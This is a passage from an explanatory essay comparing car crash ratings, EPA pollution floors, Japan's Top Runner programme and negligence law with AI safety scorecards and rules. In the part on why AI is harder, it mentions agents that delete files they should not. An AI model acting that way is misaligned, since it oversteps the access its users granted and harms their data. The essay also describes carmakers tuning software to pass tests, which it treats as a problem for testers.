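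This is unusually good evidence that the rating caused the redesigns. The two sides of a RAV4 have the same maker, the same buyers and the same laws, so none of those can explain a difference of 13 inches. (A small difference would mean little, since the steering column and pedals brace the driver's side, and results vary somewhat from test to test.)

IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. It would therefore be unfair to call this cheating. Drivers became safer, but several makers had not made the same improvements on the passenger side, which the test did not measure, as Holmström and Milgrom's work on unmeasured tasks would predict. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

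IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017, and required a rating of at least acceptable for its 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that ten of the first 13 cars rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. None had a serious structural weakness on the passenger's side, and the main remaining problem was airbags that let the passenger's head slide off. These were midsize cars rather than small SUVs, so the improvement may look larger than it was. Mueller thought some makers had started work when IIHS first said it might rate that side. By 2023 almost every vehicle IIHS tested rated good on both sides.

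IIHS could catch the problem because it didn't need a carmaker's permission or help. Its engineers could get a car and crash it in a way that no carmaker had prepared for. They knew from records of real deaths that the passenger's side was worth checking. They could then change their own criteria, and did so within 16 months. The insurers who fund IIHS pay for the injuries when a car is weak, so they have a reason to want weaknesses found.

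To rate more cars quickly, IIHS also let makers submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests. A maker could hold back a bad result, much as developers did on Chatbot Arena, but its car would then get no rating and couldn't win the top award. IIHS occasionally runs its own tests to check the makers' results.

### When almost every car gets top marks

When the small overlap test was new, about 10% of vehicles were rated good and 40% poor. Now that nearly all are rated good, a buyer learns very little from the rating, and a maker that improves its car further gets no credit. The moderate overlap test had reached the same point by 2016, when no vehicle had scored below good for more than four years.

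IIHS deals with this by replacing or retiring tests. Its current side test, introduced in 2021, hits the car with 82% more energy than the old one. In 2022 it added a dummy the size of a small woman to the back seat in its moderate overlap test, which for 27 years had used a dummy only in the driver's seat. By the 2019 awards, it had raised the requirements for Top Safety Pick+ six times.

When IIHS made back-seat protection part of its award criteria for 2025, the number of winners fell from 71 to 48, according to Autobody News' *Tougher IIHS Criteria Slash 2025 Safety Award Winners*. IIHS (2026) tightened the criteria again in March. Both awards now require a good rating in the test with a back-seat dummy, and the higher award also requires automatic brakes that work at up to 43 mph and in front of motorcycles and lorry trailers. The number of winners still rose to 63.

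A carmaker can respond quickly to a poor rating, as Nissan did when the redesigned Kicks was rated poor in the new moderate overlap test. Nissan changed the rear seat belts, and IIHS (2026) reported in October that vehicles built after June 2026 are rated good and qualify for an award. The pressure doesn't work on every maker. The latest Audi Q3 is still rated poor on that test, and in March no minivan had won either award, although families are their main buyers.

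IIHS chooses new tests largely by looking at what still kills and injures people. So, unlike SaferAI's peer ceiling or FAR.AI's minimum standard, its tests don't depend on what the best companies already do. This allowed IIHS to add a small overlap crash test when almost every carmaker was neglecting that type of crash.

Euro NCAP revises its rules every three years. Under the rules that ran from 2023 to 2025, 118 of 166 cars (71%) got five stars and only seven got fewer than four. Carmakers evidently watch the schedule. Euro NCAP tested 41 cars in 2024 and 108 in 2025, an increase it attributes partly to the tougher rules coming in 2026, along with new brands and more electric models. A rating normally stays valid for six or seven years, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, so a maker that had a car tested in December 2025 could advertise for years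 with stars earned under the easier rules.

Five stars are still common after the 2026 revision, the largest since 2009. *Euro NCAP 2026* (Hesse, 2026) reports that nine of the ten cars in November's results got five stars. So did three of the four that Euro NCAP (2026) tested under the new rules in September. The fourth, the Cupra Raval, gets four stars as standard and five with an optional safety pack. Makers knew the new rules in advance and could design for them, as the testers want, but the threshold for five stars may also be too low.

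The percentages distinguish the cars better than the stars do. November's five-star cars scored between 71% and 87% for crash avoidance. The Mercedes-Benz GLE, which already meets the five-star standard for 2027, scored highest. In September the Aion UT got five stars even though its system for reading speed limits was right only 68% of the time.

### Cars tuned to pass

Software is easier to tune to a particular test than a steel frame, which protects the driver in much the same way whether or not the crash is a test. Around the end of 2022, about three years before the 2026 rules took effect, Euro NCAP's engineers began making small changes to their tests of automatic braking and steering, such as moving the car slightly to one side or putting another car beside the target. These changes had a "tremendous effect" on how well the systems worked, Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP said in Auto Express'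 *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*. He concluded that some makers, but not all, were tuning their systems for the tests rather than for real roads.

From 2026, Euro NCAP can vary its test scenarios without telling carmakers exactly how. It also drives cars on public roads to check whether they read speed limits correctly. European law has required speed assistance in new models since 2022, but *Euro NCAP* (2026), from the road safety group ETSC, argues that the systems' usefulness depends on how reliable their information is.

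Testers use robots to steer and time the surrounding traffic so that every car faces exactly the same situation. Varying the tests makes the comparison less fair if one car meets a harder variation than another. Testers can reduce this problem by running many variations on every car and averaging the results, which is much cheaper for software tests than for crash tests.

### Why this is harder with AI

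Crash testers' greatest advantage is that many people die in cars, which lets them check their ratings against death records. To confirm a 12% difference in death rates by the usual statistical standards, researchers need roughly 1,000 driver deaths in each group of cars. Nobody can check a test for catastrophic AI misuse that way, because it would require many catastrophes. Without such records, AI testers also have much less evidence of which dangers they have overlooked, so they have to anticipate the equivalent of the overlooked passenger's side before anyone is hurt.

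AI models also change much faster than cars. IIHS took four years to discover the one-sided redesigns and eleven to publish its study of deaths. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and by 1 December Gray Swan was testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers can keep up with new releases because rerunning a test costs little; it takes computing time but doesn't destroy a car. But they can't wait years to find out whether an old model's good score was associated with less harm. Cars are starting to have a milder version of this problem. The assisted driving rating of the electric BYD Atto 3 rose from "Not Recommended" to "Good" after the maker sent out software updates and upgraded some hardware.

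Another difference is that people who buy a five-star car are mostly protecting themselves and their families. Crash ratings have been slower to address the danger a car poses to everyone else, and Euro NCAP still finds that some heavy SUVs protect their occupants very well but are unusually dangerous to people in other cars. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people who had not chosen the model, so customers have less reason to pay to prevent it.

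The method should work better for common AI harms, such as agents that delete files they shouldn't or chatbots that give dangerous medical advice. These already happen often enough to be counted. If companies had to report them, testers could compare the reports with test scores to see which tests predict real harm. They could also use the reports to choose the next test, as IIHS does with crash data.

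## Laws that set standards from what peers achieve

The US Congress first tried to control toxic air pollution with absolute thresholds alone. From 1970 the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list dangerous pollutants and limit each one strictly enough to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". This was very hard to do for many chemicals that cause cancer, because the EPA could find no risk-free concentration. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the agency had finished standards for only seven pollutants by 1990.

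That year Congress rewrote section 112 of the act. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved. Within eight years of setting a limit, the EPA must also check whether the remaining risk to health is acceptable. The makers of AI scorecards turned to comparison with peers for much the same reason as Congress, but they have no equivalent of the later check on the remaining risk.

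### A floor set by the cleanest plants

The EPA sets a separate standard for each type of plant, such as oil refineries or steel mills. Where an industry has at least 30 plants, the limit for existing ones must be no weaker than the average of the best-performing 12%, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022). A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. These minimums are called the floor, and the EPA can set stricter limits after considering cost. Smaller polluters usually face weaker standards that have no floor and need no risk review.

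The table gives invented emissions figures for an industry with 50 plants. The best 12% are the first six plants, which emit an average of 4 grams per tonne of product.

| Plant, from the cleanest | Grams emitted per tonne | What a 4-gram floor requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | Nothing |
| 2nd and 3rd | 3 each | Nothing |
| 4th | 4 | Nothing |
| 5th | 5 | A cut of 20% |
| 6th | 7 | A cut of 43% |
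| 7th to 50th | 8 to 40 | Cuts of 50% to 90% |

The floor requires 46 of the 50 plants to cut emissions, including two of the six that set it. In practice, the EPA allows for normal variation between tests, so real limits are somewhat looser. All 50 plants can comply, whereas hospitals cannot all avoid Medicare's infection penalty. A new plant would have to match the cleanest existing one, at 2 grams.

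In an industry with fewer than 30 plants, the EPA uses the five best instead. If there are only ten plants, half of the industry sets the floor, so the floor may be much less demanding. The same would happen if this rule applied to AI companies. The five best overall scores in the July 2026 AI Safety Index average 1.83, which is a C-. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would already meet that floor, and the other six companies would have to improve. For existential safety, the floor would be roughly a D-, the average of the five best grades.

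The EPA doesn't have to recalculate a floor in later reviews, according to its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026). This weakens the ratchet effect, because a plant that becomes cleaner after the EPA has set the floor doesn't automatically raise it. A plant might still prefer to look dirtier while the EPA is collecting the original data. But the floor goes out of date, so at least every eight years the EPA has to check for better pollution controls and tighten the standard if necessary. It can consider cost when it does so.

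### When the cleanest plants are still too dangerous

In the risk review, the EPA assesses the lifetime cancer risk from a plant's pollution for the person most exposed to it. If that risk is 100 in a million or more, the EPA generally considers it unacceptable and must reduce it whatever the cost. If the risk is below one in a million, the EPA need not act. Between those levels, it weighs cost and technical feasibility.

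Suppose that emissions of 4 grams in the example give the most exposed neighbour a risk of 250 in a million, and that the risk is proportional to emissions. Reducing the risk to 100 in a million would require cutting emissions to 1.6 grams, less than even the cleanest plant emits. No standard based only on peers, such as SaferAI's peer ceiling or FAR.AI's minimum standard, would require a cut that large.

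Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026), a legal submission from groups that want stricter rules, traces the EPA's limit of 100 in a million to a survey of everyday risks, such as car accidents, and not to medical evidence alone. This absolute threshold therefore also began as a comparison, but with other dangers instead of other polluters, so an industry can't loosen it by becoming more careless.

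It is hard to say how often the review has tightened a standard. The EPA's public list, *Risk and Technology Review of the National Emissions Standards for Hazardous Air*, gives the date of each review but not the result. By November 2021, the EPA had completed 101 of the 119 risk reviews that the law required, according to its Office of Inspector General, which did not record how many had changed a limit.

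Several of these reviews left the limits unchanged. Occupational Health & Safety's *EPA Elects Not to Amend Four Air Toxics Rules* (2008) describes one group of reviews in which the EPA found low risks and no better technology. In 2020 the agency kept its mercury standards for power plants unchanged, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *85 FR 40740*. It banned mercury emissions from an old type of chlorine plant in 2022, but Environmental Law Reporter's *89 FR 41648* attributes the ban to the technology review and to a decision to go beyond the floor. These cases are not a representative sample. They could mean that the floors had already made most plants safe enough, or that the EPA had underestimated the risks.

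The EPA underestimated the risk from ethylene oxide, a gas that commercial plants use to sterilise medical equipment. It reviewed the limits for these plants in 2006 and left them unchanged. Ten years later, its scientists estimated that the gas was about 60 times more likely to cause cancer than the 2006 review had assumed (Vargas, 2026, *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers*). According to Earthjustice, the EPA later estimated that the emissions its rules allowed could expose a neighbour to a cancer risk of 8,000 in a million, which is 80 times the level the agency considers acceptable.

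The EPA carried out a second risk review and tightened the limits in 2024. It expected the new rule to cut the plants' emissions by about 90% and the number of people facing an unacceptable risk from 85,000 to zero. ProPublica reported that another 2024 rule, for large chemical plants, would cut that number from 90,000 to 3,000. These are forecasts, but they suggest that a risk review can greatly reduce the danger that remains under standards based on what peers achieve.

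The EPA often reviews its standards late. In November 2021, it had overdue risk or technology reviews for 93 of 169 industries. It had completed 55 combined reviews since 2015, all but one because of a court order or legal settlement. Officials blamed workload, a lack of resources, litigation and other priorities. A company that assumes nobody will check the remaining risk for a decade or more has little reason to do better than the floor.

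The EPA may reverse its second risk review of ethylene oxide. In July 2025 the Trump administration gave 41 facilities two more years to comply, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. In March 2026 the EPA proposed withdrawing the risk-based limits. It argues that the law explicitly requires a technology review every eight years but provides for only one risk review, and that the newer cancer estimate is too uncertain. Earthjustice replies that Congress considered limiting risk reviews to the "initial promulgation" of standards and then removed those words. In 2024 a federal court upheld the EPA's use of the cancer estimate.

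If the EPA's reading prevails, the agency could not review an industry's risks again, even if new evidence showed that a pollutant was far more dangerous than previously thought. It could still tighten limits when better equipment became available at a reasonable cost. Later changes to the limits would therefore depend on what plants can achieve rather than on cancer risk.

### Japan's best product becomes the target

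Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, sets energy standards from the best product instead of an average of several good ones. Officials find the most efficient product of a given type, consider how much the technology is likely to improve, and set a target for several years later. Each manufacturer's sales of that type must meet the target on average. If the target for a refrigerator is 300 kilowatt-hours a year, a company can sell equal numbers of models that use 250 and 350. A company that misses its target first gets official advice to improve, and later risks public criticism and a small fine.

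Manufacturers did at least as well as the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had expected on two of the first products.

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |

The improvement in air conditioners means they used about 40% less electricity for the same heating or cooling. The result for refrigerators is less reliable. Japan replaced the official test in 2006 because refrigerators used far more electricity in homes than the test indicated, so manufacturers may have improved the test results more than the refrigerators themselves. Neither result shows how much efficiency would have improved without the programme.

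Some targets were probably too easy. Refrigerators beat theirs by a wide margin, even if the test overstated their efficiency, and by 2005 petrol cars had already made the improvement expected by 2010. The best product on the market doesn't always set the standard. When officials chose the car targets for 2015, they left out hybrids, which were the most efficient petrol cars but still had a small share of the market. This was arguably fair to companies that didn't make hybrids, but it meant that the targets were based on less efficient cars.

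The evidence that companies game these standards is better than the evidence that they hold back. The car standards loosen the limit on fuel use in steps as a vehicle's weight rises. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that many cars weighed just enough to qualify for an easier limit. They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of vehicles heavier in response, by 110 kilograms on average. Extra weight increases fuel use and makes a car more dangerous to other people in a crash.

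Holding back a better product is harder to detect, because a company's decision not to sell something leaves little evidence. A manufacturer has a reason to hold back because its best product can raise its own future target. But that product also raises the target for every competitor, and the manufacturer already knows how to meet it. A company that expects to stay ahead may therefore gain from selling its best product, while a company with one excellent model and many poor ones may not.

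### Tugboats without radios

When something goes wrong, courts have to decide how much an industry's usual practice should count. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, and other tugs had taken shelter, but neither of these tugs had a working receiver. The law didn't require receivers, and many tug owners didn't supply them.

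A federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that usual practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A suitable radio was cheap, and a tug towing barges badly needed storm warnings.

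Hand found that some tug owners supplied radios and others didn't, and concluded that the first group "were right, and the others too slack". His broader statement that a whole industry can be negligent went further than the facts required, although later courts have widely accepted it. One careful company can make the rest look negligent by showing that a precaution is practical. Stelling and colleagues expect something similar among AI companies.

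In American courts, a company can now generally cite its industry's usual practice as evidence in its defence, but a jury can still find it negligent. Medicine has been the main exception, because courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do. Even there, the Supreme Court of Washington state found two eye doctors negligent in 1974 for not testing a young woman for glaucoma. Eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40, since only about one in 25,000 had the disease, but the test was simple and harmless. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, has since moved towards letting juries reject a customary medical practice as unreasonable.

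An AI company sued for negligence could therefore argue that its rivals used no better safeguards, but that would not settle the case, because a court would also consider how likely and serious the harm was and what a better safeguard would have cost. Tug owners could answer those questions far more easily than AI developers can. Courts also usually act only after someone has been harmed, which is too late for an irreversible catastrophe.

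### What the newest AI rules compare

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to adopt "state-of-the-art" safety frameworks. The code treats "best practice" as whatever these developers accept as the best way to assess and reduce severe risks, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Developers therefore can't meet the standard just by agreeing that their current practices are good enough, though a better method can't become the state of the art until somebody invents it.

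The code also has an absolute requirement that a developer go ahead with a model only if it judges the severe risks acceptable. But each developer sets and justifies its own criteria, and the code sets no limit like the EPA's 100 in a million. The EU's AI Office can question a developer's criteria, so the strictness of this requirement will depend largely on the officials there.

Under the code, a developer can do less testing by pointing to a similar model, but only if that model counts as a safe reference. The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, and the developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to compare the two. The new model must also be no more capable on relevant tests and have no known differences likely to make it more dangerous. Developers will probably use their own earlier models as references more often than rivals' models, because they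 know their own best. Unlike the code, the clauses in companies' own frameworks can let a developer justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a careless rival.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to have safety frameworks that explain, among other things, how they use national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and how they reduce the risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't set a probability of catastrophe at which a developer has to stop.

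SB 53 does restrict one comparison with rivals. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source, such as a library book. That source can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't claim the exemption by showing that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer.
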